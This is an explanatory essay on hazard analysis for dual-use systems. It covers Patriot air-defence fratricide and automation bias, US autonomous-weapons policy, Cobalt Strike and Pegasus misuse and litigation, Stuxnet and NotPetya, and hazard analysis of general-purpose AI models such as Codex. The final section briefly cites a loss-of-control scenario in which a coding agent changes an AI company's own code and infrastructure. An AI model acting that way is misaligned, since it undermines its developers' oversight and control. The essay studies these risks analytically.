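After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. In Hawley's words, the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries did not fire again during the campaign. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

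It could have had serious consequences. Patriot crews had already engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

An air defence battery in wartime has no safe state. If it wrongly fires, an aircrew may die, and if it wrongly holds fire, the people it defends may die. When a pressure vessel's inlet valve closes unnecessarily, by contrast, the company only loses some production. A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function fails in the dangerous direction, but both of the battery's errors are dangerous. Making the battery slower to fire reduces one error and increases the other, so engineers cannot set a safety requirement without also deciding how well the weapon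 should perform.

Nuclear weapons designers also had to balance "always" against "never". They could require a complex signal that no accident would produce, because the person sending it was on their side, but an enemy missile sends no such signal.

### One engagement in eleven

Suppose that a battery tracks 10,000 objects during a campaign, of which 100 are hostile. It engages 99 percent of the hostile objects and, by mistake, 0.1 percent of the friendly ones:

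hostile objects engaged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

friendly objects engaged = 9,900 × 0.001 = 9.9

About one engagement in eleven is wrong (9.9 ÷ 108.9 = 0.091), although the battery makes a mistake with only one friendly object in a thousand. Friendly objects are so numerous that even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes. With the same equipment and a different number of hostile objects, the result changes completely:

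| Hostile objects among 10,000 | Hostile engaged | Friendly engaged | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The first row could describe a test range where half the targets are hostile. An army that judged the battery by its share of wrong engagements on that range would badly underestimate that share in a campaign like the one in the fourth row.

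The real campaign had even fewer hostile objects. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to 1. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of US Patriot units' 11 engagements, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. That is about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. At the example's rate of one in a thousand, the batteries would have shot down 41. The comparison is rough, because a false track led to the loss of the F/A-18 and several batteries could observe each flight. The board estimates that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was even lower.

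Stricter criteria would reduce these mistakes but let more hostile missiles through. Suppose they cut the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 percent, but the battery then stops only 90 percent of hostile missiles. In the campaign with 100 hostile missiles, the battery shoots down about nine fewer friendly aircraft and lets about nine more missiles through. If each aircraft carries two people, the change saves lives only if the missiles that get through kill fewer than two people each on average. In the campaign with 10 missiles, the battery also shoots down about nine fewer aircraft but lets only about one more missile through, so the change saves lives as long as that missile kills fewer than about 20 people on average.

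No setting is best for both campaigns, and engineers choose one years earlier, without knowing which campaign the battery will fight. The calculation also includes only one side's deaths, as does the MOD's weighing of risk against counter-risk.

### Operators who trust the machine

Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to prevent attacks on the wrong target, because the Patriot crews already had a person at the console. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and both Hawley's team and the British inquiry criticized how armies had trained them.

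Operational tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified objects, but this information was never added to operators' training. The Patriot community instead emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British inquiry found that training had not focused on spotting false alarms, and the US Army's inquiry considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

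Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations. He does not blame the operators, who followed their training. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

A human check helps only to the extent that the crew has information beyond the computer's classification. In the example with 100 hostile objects, a crew that independently caught nine out of ten false alarms would cut the friendly losses from about ten to about one, while a crew that had only the computer's classification might catch none. Operators therefore need a second source of information, such as a link to other radars, and enough time to use it.

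After 2003, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He had some stake in being proved right, having warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also concluded that crews had learned to trust the system too much. Hawley does not oppose automation as such, and argues that operators who insist on checking each missile could be overwhelmed when many arrive at once.

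### Human judgment and senior review

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It replaced a 2012 version. Under both versions, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

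The directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", an attack on something the people in charge did not mean to attack. This extends safety engineering beyond what a fuze analysis covers. The Tornado's destruction would count as an unintended engagement even if every part of the battery had worked. The strike on the school in Minab is harder to classify, because the planners apparently meant to hit that building but were wrong about what it was.

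The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also have to test weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and follow MIL-STD-882E. The phrase about judgment has no formal definition, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The Patriot shootdowns support that reasoning, since a minute's delay might have saved the Tornado but could be fatal in a missile attack. They also show the risk of leaving the level undefined. Air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", and Hawley found that developers and users thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough.

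Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. It needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment later change substantially. A change of environment matters because the same software can be reliable in one campaign and wrong half the time in another, as the table of wrong engagements shows.

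Weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery guarding a base seems to qualify, so a type of weapon with a well-documented record of hitting the wrong target can skip the review. The rationale is that these weapons have to act within seconds. They must still meet the directive's rules on testing and judgment. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

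Outsiders cannot tell whether the review works, or whether it has ever rejected a weapon, because officials have said so little about it. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reported that they repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported that they were still largely silent in June 2026.

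Even the directive's basic requirement is in dispute. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the 2012 version contained no such requirement and never used the phrase. The 2023 text supports CSIS's reading, because a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets would make little sense if a person had to select each target.

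Britain's rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, call for "appropriate human oversight", according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The version it cites dates from November 2024, so there has been little time to gather evidence of the rules' effect. A designer cannot work out from this phrase, or from the American one, how many seconds an operator needs or what the operator should be able to check.

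### Limits on area, time and target

Commanders can also reduce mistakes by keeping friendly objects out of the places where the weapon may fire, even if the computer and crew perform no better. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. In the example with 100 hostile objects, suppose such corridors keep nine out of ten friendly aircraft away from the battery. Of the 9,900 friendly objects, 990 remain. The battery wrongly engages about one of them, and the share of engagements that are wrong falls from 9 percent to 1 percent.

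Separation protects aircrews much as it protects a press operator, although an enemy who learns of a corridor can also fly down it. Separation also depends on planning. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the British inquiry found that the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the Patriots' positions and range.

Directive 3000.09 requires limits of this kind generally. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. A drone circling over a battlefield therefore has something closer to a safe state than a Patriot does, because an army can usually accept abandoning one attack.

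Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works only if its sensors can recognize them. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, which a receiver can identify by their signal, though the signal does not reveal who is standing next to the radar. Other limits become unclear once the weapon is in the air. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one, and a tank they find might not have belonged to the formation.

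Attacks on the ground are also harder to limit than air defence. Civilians carry no IFF transponders, and in a city they may outnumber soldiers by thousands to one. Legal reviews under Article 36 determine whether soldiers can direct a weapon at a military target at all, but do not establish how often it will select the wrong target in a given city.

### The rules in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, but it could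 do so without a public announcement.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked in particular about any revision that would compress testing or curtail human judgment. In 2003, Patriot missiles killed an ally's airmen and an American pilot. Meanwhile, Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

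Congress may write some of the directive's rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would codify the review and require weapons to give operators a way to intervene (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the department would have to collect data on failures and near misses. Such data might have helped before 2003, since Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

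International talks have moved more slowly. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group they wanted "meaningful human control". As of July 2026, the talks had produced draft text but no binding agreement, and governments still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

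## Cobalt Strike and commercial spyware: tools whose safety depends on permission

A bank that wants to know whether criminals could break into its network can hire a company to try. The testers look for weaknesses, use them to get in, go as far as the contract allows, and report what they found so the bank can fix it. Security engineers call this a penetration test. It often means launching "real attacks on real systems and data" with the techniques attackers use, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*.

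If the same people did the same thing to a bank that had not hired them, they would be committing a crime, even though their commands and the effects on the bank's computers would be identical. A better sensor could help a Patriot battery distinguish a friendly aircraft from a hostile missile, but an attacking program cannot distinguish between two banks with the same servers and the same flaw when only one has ordered a test.

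### Consent as the dividing line

British law makes permission decisive, and the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* contains no list of forbidden techniques. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to get access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control access and no consent from someone who does.

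An employee who is allowed to use a computer system can still commit a crime by exceeding her permission. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes an employee who was allowed to open certain client accounts. She used her access to get data she knew was off limits, and passed it to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords held that the Act covered her. It added that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of her authority, so an employment contract may be evidence of the crime.

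A hazard analysis of the software does not cover that contract. Analysts listing the hazardous events for an intrusion tool might begin with "user takes control of another computer", which is also the first item in the tool's specification. They could add "without the owner's consent" to specify the event correctly, but the program cannot detect consent.

Designers could make the tool check for consent by requiring a code from the owner of each target, much as permissive action links require a code before a nuclear weapon can be armed. But someone would have to verify who owns each target, which is difficult when a bank rents many of its computers from a cloud provider. The bigger obstacle is that the tool runs on the user's own machine. An army can guard its warheads against tampering, but a criminal with a copy of the program can modify it to remove the check.

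### Accidental damage to a client

Penetration testing also has an ordinary safety problem, because a test can crash the client's systems. NIST warns that although experienced testers can reduce this risk, "it can never be fully eliminated".

In the planning phase of a security test, testers and clients set the rules and goals and record management's approval before any testing begins. NIST (2008) calls the resulting document the rules of engagement, which sets out detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. It matters most at the edges of the client's property, where testers probing an office's wireless network can easily reach a device belonging to a visitor or the company next door. NIST therefore tells testers to check where devices are before actively scanning them. For Bluetooth, it advises scanning only when testers are certain that the devices belong to the client.

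Testers also choose tools by how likely they are to break something. Metasploit, a free collection of attack programs owned by the security company Rapid7, ranks each one. According to Rapid7's *The Modules Page*, a program with the top rank "will never crash the service". Programs near the bottom work less than half the time or are so unstable that they mostly just knock the target offline. In an earlier guide, Rapid7 (2012) described the top two ranks as safe for production systems, the ones a business depends on day to day.

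These ranks serve some of the same purposes as safety integrity levels, but with much less evidence behind them. "Never" is a stronger claim than IEC allows for any single safety system, and Rapid7 bases it on the type of flaw the program exploits, not on a measured failure rate. A measured rate would help the bank plan. If a program crashed one server in 200, a test of 400 servers would crash about two, so the bank could run the test on a Sunday night and leave out the payment system.

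The last protection is the testers' skill. NIST lists the minimum knowledge testers need for each technique, and in Britain the industry body CREST accredits testing companies and examines individual testers.

When a network's owner hires the testers, all four conditions for hazard-based engineering roughly hold: nobody wants a crash, the testers can stop, both sides can say in advance what must not happen, and the testers have no reason to cause it. These precautions don't protect the network from someone the owner never hired. A criminal may even value the reliability ranks, because a crash could alert the victim.

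### Vetting the buyers of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that imitates a skilled intruder who is already inside a network, so a company can test whether its security staff would notice one. The American company Strategic Cyber developed it and later became part of Fortra, which admits that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". Customers pay for this resemblance because defenders who practiced on an obviously harmless imitation would not learn to catch real intruders.

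Fortra cannot make Cobalt Strike safe in the wrong hands, so it tries to control who gets it. It screens every order and trial request for signs of deception, and considers the buyer's location and whether they have a plausible use for the product. It checks foreign requests against US government lists of prohibited parties. Trial copies are worse at evading defences, and licensed copies put a customer identifier in the files they generate. The US government also controls exports of the tool under code 5D002, which covers encryption software.

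Strategic Cyber LLC gave an example of this screening. A detective in a small-town police department asked for a trial from an official address. The request passed the identity checks, since the department was real and its location raised no concern, but the company refused it because it couldn't see why a small police force would need Cobalt Strike. A few days later, the company received an oddly written follow-up from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The address matched a model of office printer, and the company concluded that somebody had hacked the department. It conceded that screening reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

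Other sellers add commercial barriers. MDSec, which makes the rival tool Nighthawk, relies partly on a high price and a minimum number of licenses to deter everyone except established testing teams. It doesn't let prospective customers run trials on their own computers because it considers such trials one of the most likely ways for a product to leak.

### One leaked copy

A leaked copy of a program undermines vetting because anyone can duplicate it. The pressure-vessel calculation has no equivalent weakness, since a failed relief valve bursts one vessel and leaves the others as safe as before.

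Suppose that a seller has 2,000 customers, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking a copy, whether through theft, carelessness or dishonesty:

probability of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86

If the seller makes its vetting ten times as good, the figure falls to 18 percent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰), but over ten years it climbs back to 86 percent. Even excellent vetting therefore mostly delays a leak. The seller can use that time to release new versions so that the leaked one becomes outdated, which helps somewhat if defenders learn to recognize the old version.

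Criminals have downloaded pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, according to the National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organized crime. The agency adds that the training guides and videos supplied with the legal product help criminals with little skill or money use it. In 2021 a human rights organization asked the tool's owner about reports that a hacking group had used Cobalt Strike against Vietnamese activists. Darwin (2021), in *Business & Human Rights Resource Centre Response*, replied for the company that it vets all legitimate buyers but that attackers would inevitably obtain pirated versions.

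Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Hospitals canceled procedures and delayed chemotherapy. Microsoft counted attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

### The court order and the takedowns

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security threat information among healthcare organizations, to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. SecurityWeek reported that the three had sued 16 unidentified people, some of whom the complaint linked to the ransomware gangs Conti and LockBit. The suit included a copyright claim because the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code without a license, which the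 companies could prove without knowing who the criminals were.

Police action followed in the last week of June 2024, when the National Crime Agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the instances (86 percent) were offline.

Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, published near the second anniversary of the court order, claims that the number of unauthorised copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80 percent. It also reports that the partners had seized more than 200 domains, and that the average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra doesn't say how many copies there were at the start or how it counted them. ITPro adds only that the 80 percent figure refers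 to copies observed daily.

Recorded Future, an outside company that tracks malicious servers, reports in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) that detections of Cobalt Strike fell only slightly between 2024 and 2025. The tool still accounted for more than half of the control servers the company linked to offensive security tools, down from about two-thirds, partly because the company had begun to track more tools. Most of the two years Fortra measured came before this comparison, and Recorded Future's count is not limited to pirated copies, so both findings could be true. Together they suggest that an early fall may have leveled off. Criminals can also switch to other tools. RedGuard's share rose from about 2 to 5 percent in the same year, while Metasploit, which anyone can download without vetting, stayed in second place with more than 10 percent.

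Outsiders cannot count misuse exactly, because a licensed tester's server may look much like a gang's. Recorded Future believes that most of the tools it tracks have both kinds of user. In December 2025 the internet-scanning company Censys saw a sudden, brief increase in Cobalt Strike servers on networks that a recently founded organization had just acquired. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes the timing but does not accuse the organization of malicious intent. Censys had observed the servers but could not tell whether anyone had agreed to be attacked from them.

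The takedowns surely made crime more expensive, but as a safety measure they come after the tool is in use, and a gang can do a lot of damage to a hospital in less than a week.

### Pegasus and permission from a state

The owner of a device targeted with commercial spyware never consents. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can switch on a phone's camera and microphone and read its data, as Arab News' *US court bars Israel's NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025) describes. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry licenses the exports. Authorised use of spyware means use that a state has approved, ideally with a judge's warrant against a named suspect.

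Pirated copies are a smaller worry in this business, because NSO has few customers and controls its product tightly. The bigger worry is misuse by the customers themselves. A government that passes the vetting can use Pegasus against both drug traffickers and reporters, and its domestic law may allow both. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* concerns members of El Faro, an independent news organization in Central America, who were victims of Pegasus attacks. Because vetting only assesses how a buyer is likely to behave, these journalists also needed someone to monitor the buyer's use of Pegasus, with the power to stop it.

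They sued NSO in the United States. A federal court in California dismissed their case on September 30, 2026, and their lawyers plan to appeal.

### WhatsApp's case against NSO

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, did better. In 2019 it discovered that somebody had used a flaw in its software to send spyware to about 1,400 users, and sued NSO. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, SecurityWeek reported. It was the first American jury verdict against a commercial spyware company, according to Davis Polk, Meta's law firm.

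On October 17, 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages against NSO from $167,254,000 to $4,002,471 (MLex, *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case*, 2025). According to Courthouse News, she did not have enough basis to find NSO's behavior "particularly egregious", so the punitive award could be at most nine times the compensation. The jury had set it at about 376 times. The reduced total, including compensation, came to about $3,200 for each targeted user, all of it awarded to WhatsApp.

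In the same ruling, Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that she based the ban on the harm to a business that offers privacy as a service. WhatsApp's permission was therefore the one that mattered in court.

NSO had argued that an injunction would put its whole enterprise at risk and "force it out of business". NSO sells the ability to break into phones, so, as with the missile, the dangerous behavior is the product's function.

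The injunction has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp said that NSO was still targeting its users (Bell, 2026, *WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users*), and it asked Judge Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. She refused on October 16. WhatsApp had relied on the testimony of one Meta security engineer, and Hamilton did not find the evidence "clear and convincing" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, reports that Meta had withheld the technical markers it used to tie 23 accounts to NSO, because revealing them would have exposed its detection methods.

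The ruling leaves open whether NSO broke the injunction. It also shows that Meta has a problem that makers of saws and fuzes don't, because attackers change their methods when Meta publishes how it recognizes them. Engineers who publish how a guard failed help others build better guards, and the hazard does not change in response.

### Export controls and the Pall Mall code

Governments can also decide which foreign buyers may have these tools. Many coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) describes as a voluntary regime for exports of conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Members agree on lists of controlled items, and each government applies them through its own laws.

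In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls related to "intrusion software", roughly software designed to escape detection or defeat a computer's defences in order to extract data or run outside commands. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The members left the software itself uncontrolled so that a person with an infected laptop would not need an export license to cross a border.

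Security researchers objected mainly to the last part. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often sends its maker a description of it and a demonstration of how to exploit it. Under a literal reading of the 2013 text, that message could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A German researcher who wanted to warn an American company might have had to wait for a license while criminals used the flaw. When the US government proposed rules based on the text in 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the rules for revision. Some of the critics, including Rapid7, sold tools that the rules would have covered, but the objection was still sound.

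In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. They also narrowed the entry on software that operates intrusion software to software for "command and control", and exempted updates that run only with the authorisation of the system's owner or operator. The members had based the original 2013 controls on what software does. The 2017 exceptions depend on why someone shares technology and who has authorised the software's use, which separate a security test from a crime.

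An export license still depends on judging the buyer before the sale. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar control lists without being a member, licensed Pegasus to governments that later abused it. Export controls also don't prevent people from using pirated copies.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the later stages. Its code of practice, which more than 20 states backed in April 2025, treats governments as customers as well as regulators. It asks them to set legal limits on their own use of commercial hacking tools, with independent oversight, and to assess the risk to human rights before licensing exports. It also asks them to avoid buying from companies whose products have been involved in abuse, and to support victims. The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among its first backers. Still, a government that buys spyware can keep a record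 of every target and let a judge inspect it, which the spyware's maker cannot do.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two pieces of state malware suggest how far a designer can limit the damage in the code itself.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged responsibility. It spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, and on nearly all of them it did little except copy itself. It interfered with machinery only when it found industrial controllers set up like those at the plant. It was also programmed to stop spreading after a set date. By outside estimates it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and nobody has shown that it damaged machinery anywhere else.

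NotPetya had no comparable check. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence planted it in June 2017 in an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread automatically through any network it reached and made the computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data. It severely disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many others, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

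The attackers limited NotPetya in a sense by choosing a starting point used mainly in Ukraine. But if an international company had even one office in Kyiv, the infection could spread from there through the company's own network to its offices in other countries. Stuxnet also spread beyond its intended surroundings, but its designers, like those of a fuze, had added a second barrier that limited the damage itself.

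Developers can therefore build in limits, at least if they want them and know a great deal about the target. Stuxnet's builders must have had detailed intelligence about a single plant. Their check established only that the malware had reached the right machines. Iran had not consented to losing its centrifuges, and the attack's accuracy made it no safer for the engineers at Natanz.

Fortra can't copy the method, because it sells the same program to thousands of testers and doesn't know which networks they will be hired to attack. It could make the program block every address except those the tester lists as permitted. That would help an honest tester who mistypes an address, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from listing the victim's addresses.

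## General-purpose AI models: hazard analysis without a fixed function

The sellers of Cobalt Strike know that they are selling a tool for breaking into networks. The developer of a general-purpose AI model knows less about how its product will be used, because the model can perform many tasks that the developer did not individually specify. Large language models, the best-known examples, learn from enormous amounts of text and code and then write an answer to whatever a user types. One customer may ask for a wedding speech and another for the security flaws in a login page.

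### One request, two users

Suppose somebody pastes the code for a website's login page into a model and types "find the flaw in this code". The model replies, correctly, that a visitor who leaves the password blank can get in. The site's owner could use that answer to fix the flaw, but a criminal who had copied the code could use it to break in. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives almost the same example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", and concedes that it can be hard to tell defence from attack. A criminal can also type "my code", so the wording doesn't show whether the request is defensive.

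A HAZOP team would treat the answer as it treats the pressure in a vessel, and ask what follows if it deviates from the design:

| Answer | The owner asked | A criminal asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | The flaw stays open | He has to keep looking |
| Wrong | She wastes a day | He wastes a day |
| Late | The flaw stays open longer | He breaks in later |
| Correct and on time | She fixes the flaw | He breaks in |

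Every deviation is bad for the owner and hinders the criminal. The worst outcome for the site is in the bottom row, where nothing deviated, so the team has no failure to record. It could write "correct answer given to the wrong person", but the model receives the same words from both people. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes the general point that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see while building the model.

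The rest of the worksheet is just as hard to fill in. On the American military's risk matrix, the flaw might be negligible in a hobby game and catastrophic in the software of a hospital's drug pumps. The model's own setting matters too. In a chat window it only describes the flaw, while an agent, a model connected to tools that let it run commands, could also exploit it. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, says participants agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. Its example is a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

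Ordinary AI testing doesn't supply the entries missing from the hazard analysis. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations test a model's replies to isolated prompts, without considering who is using the model or why.

### Codex in 2022

OpenAI tried a hazard analysis of Codex before the company sold a chatbot. Codex was a language model that wrote computer code, and programmers used it through the assistant GitHub Copilot. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) adapted the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, to Codex in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

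The hazard analysis of Codex began by measuring what the model could do, a step that a plant engineer can usually skip. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It failed at code that runs several processes at once, and changing one word in a request could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Next they looked for hazards from six sources: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They graded severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They expanded the list of harms beyond deaths and injuries to include manipulation, radicalization, discrimination and serious errors of judgment. They also dropped the military's restriction to unintentional harm, since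 their losses include any injury that the model's output "causes or contributes to".

Their published sample has three hazards, rated before and after protective measures:

| Hazard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious states or groups build weapons and other safety-critical systems more easily | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: senior managers decide |
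| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has some | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: senior managers decide |

The method suits the second and third hazards well, because biased or buggy code is a defect that the developer can test for and reduce. Khlaaf and colleagues' table lists a trigger for each hazard, however, and the trigger for the weapons hazard is correct operation, in which a user gives Codex a specification and Codex carries it out successfully.

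The hazard analysis of Codex found no barrier against the weapons hazard. It rated the hazard as improbable because Codex wasn't good enough to build weapons. A better model would make the hazard more likely, and on the analysis's scale, changing the rating from "improbable" to "occasional" changes the verdict from acceptable to "stop operations". Customers wanted a better model, so the improvements that made the product succeed would also remove its safety margin.

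The proposed measures were to limit how many requests a user could make and how much supporting code Codex could generate. With these measures, the severity in the table drops from catastrophic to major. It is hard to see why, because a weapon that takes longer to build can kill just as many people, but both ratings lead to the same decision. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that nobody yet knew how much each measure would reduce the risk.

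They also expected the rating to go out of date, which it has, and asked for continuous re-evaluation. By June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) could use a coding agent that changes an AI company's own code and infrastructure as its standard scenario.

### Fixing the setting first

A year after the Codex analysis, its lead author, Khlaaf (2023), criticized it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. She writes that the Codex list of hazard sources was too general to lead an analyst to particular hazards. She also objects to borrowing techniques from hardware safety, because engineers can measure how often a relay wears out, but an AI model's failures are systematic, like software bugs. Many of the tools that build confidence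 in ordinary software don't transfer either, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns.

She also criticizes the habit of treating an AI system as safe once it does what people intended. She argues that safety engineering has to consider the harm that the intention itself may do to others. Her view of the field is broader than the one in the defence standards, which exclude a weapon's intended victims by definition. It also fits the literal wording of IEC 61508 better than common practice does.

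Khlaaf's remedy is a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. She borrows the idea from self-driving cars, where an operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as highways in clear weather. Showing that a car is safe in those conditions doesn't show that it is safe on city streets in snow. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

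To define a use, analysts go through five lists: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Her lists contain 17 applications, eight kinds of people and seven kinds of assets. These three lists alone give

17 × 8 × 7 = 952 combinations

Choosing one application leaves 56, which a team could work through in a few weeks.

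The flaw-finding request becomes manageable in the same way. Suppose a bank lets its own programmers use the model, connects it only to the bank's own code, and sends every flaw it finds to the security team. A request about somebody else's code is now a deviation, which software can detect by checking where the code came from. Much like the client of a penetration test, the bank owns the target and can give permission.

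The bank's analysis may become outdated, though. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, while AI models keep changing through retraining and new tools, often outside the control of the company that uses them. The bank could end up using a model with abilities its analysts never considered.

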